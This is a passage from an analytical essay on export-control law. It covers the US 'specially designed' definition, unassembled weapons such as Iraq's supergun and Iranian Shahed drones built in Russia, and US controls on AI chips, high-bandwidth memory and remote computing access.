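| (b)(6) | A part developed for unlisted products, alone or together with products listed only for anti-terrorism reasons | Records from its development |

Paragraph (b)(1) preserves old rulings and lets exporters ask for new ones. An exporter who thinks a part is too minor to control can apply to the Commerce Department, but the Commerce, State and Defense departments must all agree. The bureau did not want to exclude "insignificant" parts in general, because exporters would disagree about which parts those were.

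Paragraph (b)(2) applies to a fastener regardless of its material or the purpose its maker designed it for. The Industrial Fasteners Institute, a trade association, had asked the bureau to confirm that an unusual size, material or coating would not make a bolt specially designed. It would have accepted an exception for fasteners that make an aircraft harder to detect, but the final text of (b)(2) has no such exception. Software can qualify for any of the exclusions except (b)(2).

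A note to the definition prevents circular use of (b)(3). Commerce lists certain tractors only for anti-terrorism reasons, along with their specially designed parts. A gasket used only in those tractors does not qualify for the exclusion as a part of an ordinary product, because use in the tractors would then exempt the same parts that the listing controls. The exclusion does apply if an unlisted pick-up truck in production uses the same gasket.

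### Proving what a part was for

Paragraphs (b)(4), (b)(5) and (b)(6) all depend on what the developer knew while designing the part. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a developer cannot ignore an obvious military use. Later sales make no difference, so a valve developed for both farm tractors and army trucks keeps its exclusion even if only armies buy it.

The exporter must hold documents from the time of development that together prove the claim. The regulations give concept designs, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications and contracts as examples. One company asked the bureau to add military specifications to these examples, but the bureau refused because such specifications generally do not determine an item's classification. A reseller must get the evidence from the developer or another reliable source.

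A developer without documents cannot use these three exclusions, even if it had civilian customers in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that many companies would see this as more aggressive than the policy they were used to. The need for proof was new, but the bureau argued that the idea behind (b)(4) was old, namely that a part deliberately made for both controlled and uncontrolled products is not specially designed for the controlled ones.

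That idea is hard to reconcile with the Lachman ruling. The panel in that case would probably qualify for (b)(4), and the letter promising extra capacity could now help the defendants prove that they had planned for both presses. Requiring early records makes it harder to invent a harmless second use afterwards, but it does not stop a company that plans one from the start. End-use controls would still apply to a sale to a missile laboratory.

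### One fuel pump, modified in two ways

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) illustrates the production exclusion, (b)(3), with a fuel pump used in a civil aircraft that is in production and listed only for anti-terrorism reasons. The pump's maker then adapts it for a military aircraft.

Suppose first that the maker changes only the pump's shape, so that it fits the space available in the military aircraft. An exporter would work through the definition like this:

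1. The pump is for use in a listed aircraft, so (a)(2) covers it.
2. It has no official ruling and is not a fastener, so (b)(1) and (b)(2) do not help.
3. It does the same job as the civil pump, with the same performance.
4. Its form has changed, but solely to make it fit. The regulations treat such a part as "equivalent".
5. Paragraph (b)(3) therefore excludes it, and it is not specially designed.

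In the bureau's other version, the maker also uses stronger materials so that the pump can work at a higher pressure. Pressure is one of the regulations' measures of performance, so the two pumps are no longer equivalent. The military pump is specially designed and falls under 9A610.x unless another exclusion applies, for example because the maker has records showing that it developed the stronger pump for civil aircraft too.

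In a third version, the maker uses a stronger alloy but leaves the pressure unchanged, so the pump performs exactly as before. However, the regulations count material as part of a product's form, and the maker did not change the material for fit. On a literal reading, this pump is not equivalent either.

Companies had asked the bureau to allow minor changes in general. It refused because the same change might be trivial in one product and important in another. As a compromise, it allowed changes for fit, such as a new mounting bracket, without requiring anyone to judge their importance.

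### The same test for software

The regulations define these terms for software. Form is the software's design, logic flow and algorithms, and fit is its ability to connect with another item. Function is what the software does, and performance capability is how effectively it does it.

Suppose a firm sells a program that reads the engine sensors of the same civil aircraft and warns mechanics when a bearing is wearing out. An air force wants it for a military aircraft, and a list entry covers software specially designed for maintaining the military aircraft. If the firm rewrites only the code that reads the sensor data, so that the program can connect to the military aircraft but otherwise works as before, paragraph (b)(3) should exclude it. If the firm also installs a new algorithm that detects wear much earlier, the program's form and performance both change, and it loses the exclusion.

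The result is less certain for the first version than for the pump, because the regulations define "equivalent" only for a "commodity", which excludes software. Officials would presumably apply the same idea to interface code, but the text does not require them to.

The definition is also harder to apply to products that are updated often. A note allows a product to stay in production while its maker improves its reliability, reduces its cost or adds features, but a new version that changes its basic performance goes back into development. A pump maker might make such a change once in ten years, but a software firm could make one several times a year and would have to compare the civil and military versions again each time.

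### When a part enters ordinary production

The production exclusion applies even if the maker originally designed the part for a weapon. The bureau reasoned that once an ordinary product uses a part, the part has "crossed over into broader commercial applicability". The bureau also did not want the list for less sensitive items to be stricter than the Munitions List, which already had exceptions for some parts in normal commercial use.

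It also held that if a part is important enough to control regardless of what its designer intended, the government should name it on a list. A catch-all entry covers parts that no official has examined, so it gives little reason to think that a particular part is dangerous, and civilian use is fair evidence that the part is not.

The text of (b)(3) sets no minimum number of sales. A discontinued product counts too, because the exclusion covers any ordinary product that "is or was" in production. A part that has become ordinary therefore does not become specially designed again when armies start buying more of it.

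A catch-all control on a technology that spreads quickly may last only until the first ordinary product with an equivalent part goes into production. No official has to approve or announce the change. The control still covers parts that perform better than their commercial equivalents, until commercial products catch up. This suits a government that wants to protect a military lead without restricting common goods, but it works badly for parts that are still dangerous once they are widely used.

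Officials can keep such a part under control by giving it its own entry with technical limits. That takes a new regulation, and the limits go out of date fastest in industries where products improve fastest. Rapid technical change therefore weakens both methods, although a named entry at least stays until an official decides to remove it.

### Complexity and repeated reviews

The bureau received 31 comments on its 2012 draft. Most commenters considered the draft a significant improvement on the previous year's version, but many still found it complex or ambiguous. ION Geophysical pointed out that only one case on the meaning of "specially designed" had gone to trial in 24 years. The company thought the new definition mainly served the transfer of military parts but would require companies with purely commercial products to learn terms borrowed from weapons controls.

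The Bureau of Industry and Security simplified the text and put its *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* on its website. The tool takes exporters through the questions in order, but comes with a warning that it does not guarantee the result. ION had also asked for a formal study of the effects on small firms. The bureau declined, arguing that small firms are less likely to need a lawyer for a defined term than for an undefined one. It conceded that the definition might increase the number of controlled items.

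An exporter may have to review the same part three times, in what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls a "cascading review". The exporter first asks whether the part is specially designed for something on the Munitions List, using the State Department's definition. If it is not, the exporter applies Commerce's definition to the 600 series, and then perhaps again to the rest of Commerce's list. A part may well count as specially designed in the second review even if it did not in the first, because the .x paragraphs cover less sensitive military parts that the Munitions List no longer controls.

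Exporters can save time by checking the exclusions first. For a bolt, they need to check only (b)(2). The analysis takes the most work for parts such as actuators and circuit boards, whose civil and military versions differ slightly.

ION's most persuasive criticism was that the phrase "as a result of development" would make exporters investigate the designer's intentions, which the bureau had said they should not have to do. The bureau removed the phrase from (a)(2) but kept it in (a)(1). Half of the exclusions also still depend on what the designer knew, which exporters have to guess if no documents record it.

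Several companies said that the records for decades-old parts might have disappeared. The bureau replied that a part developed for ordinary products had probably been used in one since, so its exporter could rely on (b)(3) instead. This works for a successful civilian part, but it doesn't help a company that developed a part for both markets and found only military customers. If that company loses its files, the part becomes specially designed even though the hardware hasn't changed. An exporter who later finds the documents can review the part again.

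### Conflict with the missile regime's wording

One company urged the Bureau of Industry and Security to adopt the missile regime's exclusive-use standard for the whole list. The bureau refused because it thought the standard would not adequately protect national security and did not suit the many ways the list uses "specially designed". Two others cited the COCOM minutes of 1975, which the bureau dismissed because COCOM no longer existed. That reason is weak, since some of Commerce's entries came from COCOM's list.

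On the conflict, the bureau argued that the United States may choose its own definition as long as it keeps its commitments to the regimes. Of the four main regimes, only the missile regime defines "specially designed".

Each definition covers some items that the other does not. The acid pump that a chemical firm strengthened for a rocket maker falls outside the regime's definition, but it is probably specially designed under the American one, since the firm made it for a rocket and changed its performance. The regime allows this difference because its members may control more than the common list requires.

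A bolt made solely for a rocket stage raises the opposite problem. It has no other use, so it meets the regime's definition, but (b)(2) excludes it from the American one. If a regime entry covered specially designed components of that stage, the United States would formally be controlling less than it had agreed to. The practical risk is small, because a country that can build rocket stages can make its own bolts. Even so, the bureau's claim that its definition is consistent with the regime's is hard to accept, unless "consistent" means only that the two rarely differ on parts that matter.

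### The definition in 2025 and 2026

The wording of paragraphs (a) and (b) has not changed since 2013. The text in force on 11 August 2026 matches the older copy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Complete list of Key terms used in the "Specially Designed" Decision Tool*. The bureau has revised a note that names the entries it treats as listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, which affects what counts as an ordinary product. On 19 November 2026 it amended the part of the regulations that contains the definition, but its summary of that rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes changes to chip controls and none to "specially designed".

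The bureau has, however, given new guidance on how to apply the definition. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that the drone rule of August 2026 addressed drones that are not on the Munitions List. If a maker adds even one minor feature for a military customer that it would not include for civil or commercial buyers, it should review the drone as a possible military aircraft under 9A610.

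This is a low threshold for starting a review. If officials also used it to decide the result, it would be hard to reconcile with paragraph (a)(1), under which the garage door opener was not controlled because its properties were not central to setting off explosives. Whether they use it only to start a review matters because a complete drone cannot use the exclusions in paragraph (b). The bureau said other capabilities might also make a drone military, but declined to name them.

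The same rule added a .y paragraph for lightly controlled parts of military drones, including brackets, carrying cases, chargers and propellers. Exporters of these parts no longer need to work out whether the .x paragraph covers them.

The rule may also have widened the production exclusion without changing its wording. Many drones that fly for less than three hours are now controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. If they count as ordinary products, a motor or camera mount that they share with a military drone is no longer specially designed for the military one. This is uncertain because (b)(3) refers to a list entry controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and the entry for these drones also includes models that fly for longer and are controlled for national security reasons.

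## Weapons shipped as parts: Iraq's supergun and Iranian drones in Russia

The American definition of "specially designed" applies to one part at a time. When an exporter ships every part of a machine together, officials have to decide whether to treat the shipment as parts or as the complete machine.

### Unassembled goods in customs law

Customs officers often have to decide whether a shipment of parts counts as the finished article, because the duty on a bicycle may differ from the duty on bicycle parts. Most trading countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, a common set of numbered headings with shared rules of interpretation. Under General Rule 2(a), which Bangladesh Customs reproduces, a heading that names an article also covers an unfinished version with the "essential character" of the finished one, and the article "presented unassembled or disassembled". An unassembled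 bicycle in a box is therefore classified as a bicycle, and probably still is if the saddle is missing.

The rule applies to goods as the importer presents them. If frames arrive in March and wheels arrive in June, they are classed separately as frames and wheels. Packing can also matter. Under a similar rule in an older tariff, the American customs authority (CBP, 1990) did not class engine assemblies and other golf car components as unassembled golf cars, because they came in bulk and not in kits with the exact number of parts for each car.

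Rule 2(a) settles only the customs heading, not whether the goods need an export license.

### Sets of parts in export control law

The Commerce Department has a partial equivalent in *Part 770*, a set of interpretations from its Bureau of Industry and Security. In one example, the exporter classifies a spare bearing as a bearing. If the bearing ships loose with all the other parts of a "knocked-down" machine, the exporter classifies the complete machine instead. This can loosen a control as well as tighten it, since a listed bearing may need no license when it ships with an unlisted machine.

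Interpretation 2 covers parts already built into a machine. The license or exception for the machine also covers its parts, provided that they are "normal and usual components" or that the exporter did not build them in "as a device to evade" a license requirement. Read literally, the "or" means that a normal component is covered even if the exporter's whole purpose was evasion, though officials would presumably resist that reading. For an unusual component, the test is the exporter's motive, whereas the test in the EU's principal element note is the part's value and importance.

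Neither interpretation helps much with the milling machine in three crates if the crates leave separately. Under Interpretation 5, a machine tool and its controller need a license as a system if either one needs a license. But either one shipped alone is classified "without regard to the other parts of a possible system". Splitting the order therefore avoids the license requirement for the whole system, unless a crate holds something with its own entry on the control list or an end-use control applies.

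Neither the missile regime's Annex nor the Wassenaar lists contain a general rule that a complete set of parts counts as the finished item. The closest wording is in the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the regime for nuclear exports, which allow the export of a reactor's "whole set of major items" only under the procedures that apply to listed nuclear goods. The guidelines do not address sets that arrive in instalments or from several suppliers. A general note adds that transferring component parts should not defeat the controls, but in July 2023 the members were still seeking "a workable definition for component parts".

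The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which binds its members, also does not treat a set of parts as a weapon. Article 4 requires states to control parts exported "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a tank, artillery piece or other covered weapon, and to apply the treaty's tests for exporting the weapon itself (Tractatenblad, 2013). The text does not specify whether one shipment has to provide the whole capability. In *Parts and Components*, a statement to the treaty's members, Kirkham (2026) called the regulation of parts one of the "most overlooked weaknesses" in how states apply the treaty.

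### Steel tubes for Iraq

In the late 1980s Iraq was secretly trying to build a gun with a one-metre bore. Its designer was Gerald Bull, an artillery engineer whose firm, Space Research Corporation, was based in Belgium. British forges made the steel sections that were to form the barrel.

The forges asked the government about the orders before they shipped anything. Nicholas Ridley, the trade secretary, gave Parliament the dates in April 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Walter Somers, a forge in the West Midlands, asked in June 1988 whether it needed a license to send metal tubes to Bull's firm. In July, Sheffield Forgemasters asked about tubes for Iraq that it said were equipment for making polyethylene, a process that runs at very high pressure. Walter Somers also asked about that contract in August. The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) told both firms that they did not need licenses.

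The cover story was well chosen, because a thick, high-pressure steel tube looks much the same in a chemical plant as in a gun. Peter Lilley, Ridley's successor, explained in a written answer that the buyers had also put the number of a genuine Iraqi petrochemical project, PC2, on their orders (Hansard, 1990).

The first parts of Iraq's supergun left Britain in early 1989 and the last on 5 April 1990, according to the government's account in Hansard (1992). Five days later, customs officers at Teesport, in north-east England, detained eight large tubes. The Independent reported at the time that the export documents had made the officers suspicious and that the containers bore the name of an Iraqi petrochemical project. Ministry of Defence experts concluded that the tubes were parts of a gun bigger than any they had seen.

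Opposition members of Parliament said that 44 tubes had already reached Iraq, a number Ridley would not confirm. When a member used it again in a written question that December, Lilley did not dispute it in his answer (Hansard, 1990). If the number is right, customs stopped only 8 of 52 tubes. But Ridley said Iraq could not build a complete full-sized gun from the parts Britain had supplied. Other governments then stopped more parts in Turkey and elsewhere in Europe. After the Gulf War, United Nations teams destroyed a smaller 350-millimetre gun and components of the one-metre gun, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

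### What officials knew

Ridley told the Commons that his department had not known until a few days earlier that the tubes were for a gun. Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative MP who had contacted the government on behalf of Walter Somers, immediately challenged him. Miller said that more than two years earlier he had offered to have the firm withdraw from the contract or to let the authorities trace the goods.

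Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, investigated the affair as part of a wider inquiry into exports to Iraq. The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996) printed extracts from his report, including a Security Service note of 5 July 1988 about two tubes, 6 and 12 metres long, that Bull's firm had asked a company to make. A Ministry of Defence scientist had considered three possible uses for them: pressure vessels, nuclear equipment (which he thought unlikely) and gun barrels.

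The DTI kept no written record of what Miller and Walter Somers had told it or of its own advice to the firm, so its licensing staff could not connect the Walter Somers order with the one at Forgemasters. The DTI had consulted the Ministry of Defence about the first order but not the second, according to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1990). Walter Somers also reported that someone had approached it about aiming equipment, which would have had little use in a polyethylene plant. Officials replied that they would refuse a license for the equipment, but they did nothing more because they saw no link to any other order.

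Scott found clear evidence that some officials suspected before October 1989 that the Walter Somers tubes were probably for artillery. The foreign intelligence service reported in December 1989 that Iraq was developing an "ultra long-range gun", but its digest did not mention British companies. The DTI had already had another opportunity to check, because Forgemasters wrote to it again in August 1989 and received a reply on 3 November, according to Hansard (1990).

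Britain could have stopped the tubes without a new rule on parts. British law already required a license for components of a gun, and Ridley said his department would have refused one had it known the purpose. But each office held a different piece of the evidence. A better definition of "component" would have made little difference to an official who believed the tubes were for a chemical plant.

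Gordon Brown, then the opposition's trade spokesman, suggested that another entry on the list could have required a license for the tubes even if they were petrochemical pipe. Ridley maintained that exporters could send material for petrochemical works without a license. If Brown was right, a technical limit on pressure pipe might have made the order subject to licensing without anyone having to guess its purpose, but legitimate orders for such pipe would have needed licenses too.

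### The failed prosecutions

Customs charged Peter Mitchell, the managing director of Walter Somers, and Christopher Cowley, a metallurgist on the project. It withdrew the charges before trial, at Sheffield magistrates' court on 15 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

Julian Bevan, the senior government barrister on the case, had read about 4,000 pages of evidence and saw no reasonable prospect of a conviction, according to The Independent. Customs wanted to prosecute anyway. *Advice on supergun 'ignored'* (Connett, 1994) reports that a senior Customs official feared a "hammer blow" to Customs' credibility and that Customs leaders argued that the circumstances were exceptional. Sir Patrick Mayhew, the Attorney General, disagreed and found the evidence inadequate.

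The firms' inquiries must have weakened the prosecution's case. The Herald reported that Bevan's own briefing referred to approaches to both ministries two years before the seizure. In the Lachman case, by contrast, the jury could hold it against the defendant that he had never asked Commerce for a ruling. Prosecutors will struggle to prove that a company deceived officials if it showed them its drawings, even if someone at the company had guessed what the parts were for.

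### Changes to British controls

In December 1990 Britain introduced an end-use control for goods that an exporter knows or suspects are for chemical or biological weapons. It extended the control to nuclear weapons and missiles in 1991, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1992). An ordinary artillery piece falls outside those categories, so the control would have covered the supergun only if the exporter knew or suspected that the gun would fire such weapons. A high-ranking Iraqi defector later said that the gun could have delivered a nuclear device.

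The changes to office procedure addressed the failure more directly. Exporters now had to put their inquiries in writing, state the end use and end user in full, and say on the application form whether the goods were for military use. DTI's *Britain's Export Control System* (1996) adds that staff did a technical assessment of every application and that a new compliance unit made about 300 visits to companies a year. Applications for individual licenses had fallen from over 97,000 in 1987 to 17,007 in 1994, which left staff more time for the difficult ones.

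Written records would probably have revealed the link between the two forges, but they would not have helped if the buyer had used forges in two countries, or if the firms had been less suspicious and never asked.

### Shahed drones and the plant at Alabuga

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian drone that flies to a target and explodes on it. It has a small piston engine, a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms and a range of well over 1,000 kilometres. Its range puts it on the missile regime's list, but its small payload keeps it in Category II. Russia, the buyer, is a member of the regime, but Iran has never been one.

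Iran at first supplied Russia with complete drones. The White House warned in July 2022 that Iran was preparing to send several hundred drones, and Ukraine displayed wreckage that September. In June 2023 American officials released a satellite image of a planned factory in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and said Russia was receiving materials from Iran to build drones there.

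In August 2023, The Washington Post described leaked documents that set out a plan to build 6,000 drones in Russia by the summer of 2025. Russian workers would first assemble drones that Iran sent in parts. The plant would then make the airframes itself and fit them with Iranian engines and electronics. It would build the last 4,000 or so drones with little or no Iranian help. The kits were a way for Russia to learn to make the drones, much as India had hoped to learn from the two Russian rocket engines in its 1991 contract.

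Russia was making the drones by then. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined wreckage in Kyiv in July 2023 and found airframes made differently from the Iranian ones, with Russian electronic modules inside. A Ukrainian intelligence official told CNN that by August 2025 about 90 percent of the production stages took place at Alabuga or elsewhere in Russia, and that the plant had completed the 6,000 drones about a year early.

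Rule 2(a) classifies a crate holding all the parts of a Shahed drone as a complete drone. This made no practical difference because the crates crossed the Caspian Sea from an Iranian port to a Russian one, and neither government wanted to stop them. Until October 2023, a United Nations resolution required Iran to get Security Council approval before exporting items on the missile regime's list. The United States, Britain and France accused Iran of breaking it, but Russia could veto any response by the Council. Other governments could act only against the parts that Iran and Russia bought abroad.

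### Western chips in the wreckage

Ukrainian investigators removed 52 components from one Shahed-136 shot down in 2022, and CNN reported that 13 American companies had apparently made 40 of them. The others came from firms in Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Taiwan and China. Most of the 52 were ordinary chips and connectors of the kind found in cars and household appliances, and many could be exported to most destinations without a license.

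Three years later, the factory had not run short of foreign components. After an attack in early October 2025, President Zelensky said that the roughly 500 drones Russia had launched contained more than 100,000 foreign-made components, or about 200 each. That count presumably includes very small parts, so it is not comparable with the 52 components from 2022.

### Rules for goods that anyone can buy

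Governments responded with controls that depend more on a part's destination than its design. In February 2023 the United States applied a foreign direct product rule to Iran's drone program. Unlike the de minimis rule, this kind of rule can require an American license for a chip made in Asia with no American content, if the maker used certain American technology or equipment. The 2023 rule covered even ordinary electronics under certain customs codes if they were going to Iran, and Commerce extended an existing rule for Russia to the same goods.

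The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan also drew up a common list of high-priority items, which had grown to 50 customs codes by February 2024. The top tier has four codes, all for integrated circuits. The codes are broad, so the one for processors and controllers covers chips for washing machines as well as drones. But a bank clerk or freight agent can read a customs code without knowing any engineering, and researchers can follow the trade in published statistics. If a small company in Central Asia that has never dealt in electronics suddenly orders a million dollars' worth of processors, the code alone gives a bank or freight agent enough reason to question the order.

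The codes work only if the shipper declares the goods honestly. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese engines for a similar Russian drone, the Garpiya, had been shipped to Russia labelled as industrial refrigeration units, so a search for the engines' code would have missed them. Parts for Iraq's supergun had been similarly mislabelled as petrochemical tubes 35 years earlier.

Britain added another control in 2026. According to the University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls*, an exporter now needs a license to send sanctioned goods to a third country if the government has told it that they may be diverted to a sanctioned destination. The control covers goods that are not on the British export control lists. It applies whether or not the exporter suspects diversion, so it can cover sales of cheap chips that give the seller no reason for suspicion. But officials have to identify the suspicious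 buyer first, and a smuggler can replace a trading company in a few days.

### Higher prices, more drones

The controls made parts more expensive. Bank of Finland researchers found in 2025 that the average price of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for the same goods sold elsewhere. Higher quality or Russian demand may explain some of the difference.

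Export controls did not stop drone production from growing. A Ukrainian intelligence official told CNN in August 2025 that Alabuga was making more than 5,500 drones a month, and that each cost about $70,000, down from about $200,000 in 2022. These are Ukrainian estimates, and Ukraine had reasons to stress the threat. But AFP, using the Ukrainian air force's daily figures, counted 6,297 long-range drones launched at Ukraine in July 2025. That total includes cheap decoys, but it is still hard to reconcile with a serious shortage of parts.

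Costs could fall while chips became dearer because chips are a small part of the total. Suppose that the foreign electronics in a drone would normally cost $2,000. An 87 percent markup adds

2,000 × 0.87 = $1,740,

which is about 2.5 percent of $70,000. Mass production and local airframes could easily save more than that. The controls may still have delayed the plant or made some drones less reliable, and nobody can observe how many it would have built without them. As a way of cutting output, though, raising the price of a cheap part has little effect unless the part becomes unobtainable.

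### Why the tubes were easier to stop

Few forges could make the supergun's barrel sections, and each section was too big to hide among other goods. Once experts saw the sections alongside the documents, they could think of only one use for them. Britain's Department of Trade and Industry missed the order because its officials did not share what they knew, and a phone call between the right two people in 1988 could have stopped it.

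A phone call could not establish the intended use of a microcontroller that distributors sell by the million. An inspector who opens the box finds a product with thousands of legitimate uses, and its maker may have sold it to a wholesaler two years earlier.

Seizing only some of the parts also does less to stop drones. A gun barrel is useless with a section missing, so seizing 8 tubes out of 52, about 15 percent, could keep a gun from being completed. Seizing 15 percent of a shipment of chips leaves enough for 85 percent of the drones, and the buyer can order replacements. Engines fall in between, since they are bulkier than chips and come from far fewer manufacturers. But the Garpiya's engine manufacturer was in China, beyond the direct reach of the governments that wanted to stop it.

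## Memory, chips and servers: controls on the parts of AI computers

The processors that train and run AI models are easier to control than the chips in a Shahed drone. Few companies can design them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and a single processor can cost as much as a car. The United States has restricted exports of the fastest ones to China since October 2022. It later extended the controls to the memory and silicon that go into a processor, and to the data centers that contain thousands of processors.

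### How Commerce measures a chip

Entry 3A090 on the Commerce list covers AI chips. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

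1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

On 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations, which gives the same result.

| Entry | What it covers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | The most powerful processors | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | Less powerful data-center processors | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 |
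| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory | More than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |
| 4A090 | Computers and assemblies that contain processors above these limits | None of its own |

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Commerce added it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Without it, a buyer could have filled a data center with connected small chips, each below the TPP limit.

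The 2022 version of the entry applied only to chips with a fast link to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower links, and the 2023 revision dropped the link-speed condition. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the limits in 3A090.b. But the H20's memory could supply 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100's 3,350. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip with equally fast memory or links.

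### Why memory became a controlled part

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor in the same package, joined to it by thousands of very short connections. Its speed matters most when a model is producing text. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, so that they take up 70 gigabytes. To produce each word or piece of a word for a single user, the processor has to read nearly all of them. An H100 can do this at most

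3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 times a second,

however fast it can multiply. Serving many users at once makes better use of each reading, but slow memory still leaves a fast processor waiting.

Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, made nearly all of this memory in 2024. That December, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave it a separate export control entry in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the government wanted to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

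Whether the entry covers a memory stack does not depend on which processor the stack is for. Officials divide the stack's speed by its area, and the limit is 2. A stack that supplies 819 gigabytes a second from 110 square millimetres scores about 7.4, while ordinary computer memory scores far below 2.

China could also try to make its own stacks, so the December 2024 rule changed the definition of an advanced chip used to decide which factories face end-use controls. The new definition covers ordinary memory chips with cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres (Holland & Knight, 2024). Manufacturers stack these chips to make high-bandwidth memory.

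Memory already packaged with a processor falls outside 3A090.c if the package's dominant function is processing. The limits for processors then apply to the package. If the package's only logic chip is there to control the memory, the package still counts as memory.

This test differs from the EU's principal element note, under which officials ask whether the buyer could remove the part. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis alleged in April 2025 that suppliers had exploited the difference by packaging Samsung memory with a cheap logic chip, using solder weak enough for Chinese buyers to remove the memory. If so, officials could argue that processing was never the package's dominant function, though this would be harder to argue if the supplier had used a slightly better logic chip.

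In 2026 it became easier to export some high-bandwidth memory to China inside a processor than on its own. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, and each chip contains 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

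Controlling loose memory more strictly than H200s resembles the missile regime, which treats factories more strictly than missiles. A Chinese company that buys H200s has to go back to Nvidia for more, while one that buys loose memory can use it to build competing processors. The comparison is weaker if buyers can cheaply salvage the memory from H200s.

### The dies that reached Huawei

American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei since 2020. But in October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon inside a chip's packaging that holds its circuits.

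TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the Huawei part. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei, and the United States put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Government sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million processors.

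A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, knows exactly what it is making but relies on the customer to say what it is for, much like the British forges that made Iraq's gun barrel. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, officials now presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer meant it for data centers. In general, a logic chip is advanced if it was made with a 16-nanometre process or a newer one.

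Many phone and car chips meet that description, so the rule included ways to rebut the presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three, which involve approved chip designers, approved packaging companies, and designers who meet set criteria. Companies have to apply to the bureau for approval.

For other designers, the 2025 rule relied on a count of transistors, the tiny switches in a chip. The foundry could package the chip itself outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, or an approved packaging company could do it. Whoever packaged it then had to attest that the finished package held fewer than 30 billion transistors. A die of 600 square millimetres with 90 million transistors per square millimetre has

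600 × 90 million = 54 billion transistors,

so it would fail. A phone chip of 100 square millimetres made by the same process would have 9 billion and pass. Splitting the larger design into three dies of 18 billion each would not help if the customer wanted all three in one package, because the limit applies to the package. This is why the rule depends on a trusted company doing the packaging. A customer who received loose dies could join them later.

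The foundry can measure a chip's area and transistor density without asking what the customer intends to do with it. However, a control based on these measurements also covers some large but harmless chips, whose designers then need approval or a license.

On 19 November 2026 Commerce reduced these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The change affects designers in any country to which AI chip exports require a license, a group that now includes Singapore and Malaysia as well as China. A Chinese designer can therefore gain less by setting up a subsidiary in a nearby country.

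### Renting chips in another country

A company that cannot import AI chips can rent time on them over the internet. Commerce decided in 2009 that selling computing power this way was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that would have needed a license to be shipped to Shanghai. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

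In May 2026 Commerce confirmed that its license requirement for advanced chips depends on where a company is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license wherever it operates, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The requirement still did not cover companies that rented chips owned by someone else.

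The rule of 19 November addresses them with an end-use control. A supplier needs a license to export advanced chips or servers if it knows that they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of TPP in total. In H100s, that is

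12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 processors.

An earlier official figure supports this conversion. A January 2025 rule, which Commerce never enforced, set quotas of 790 million units per country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that to roughly 50,000 high-end processors, or 15,800 units each.

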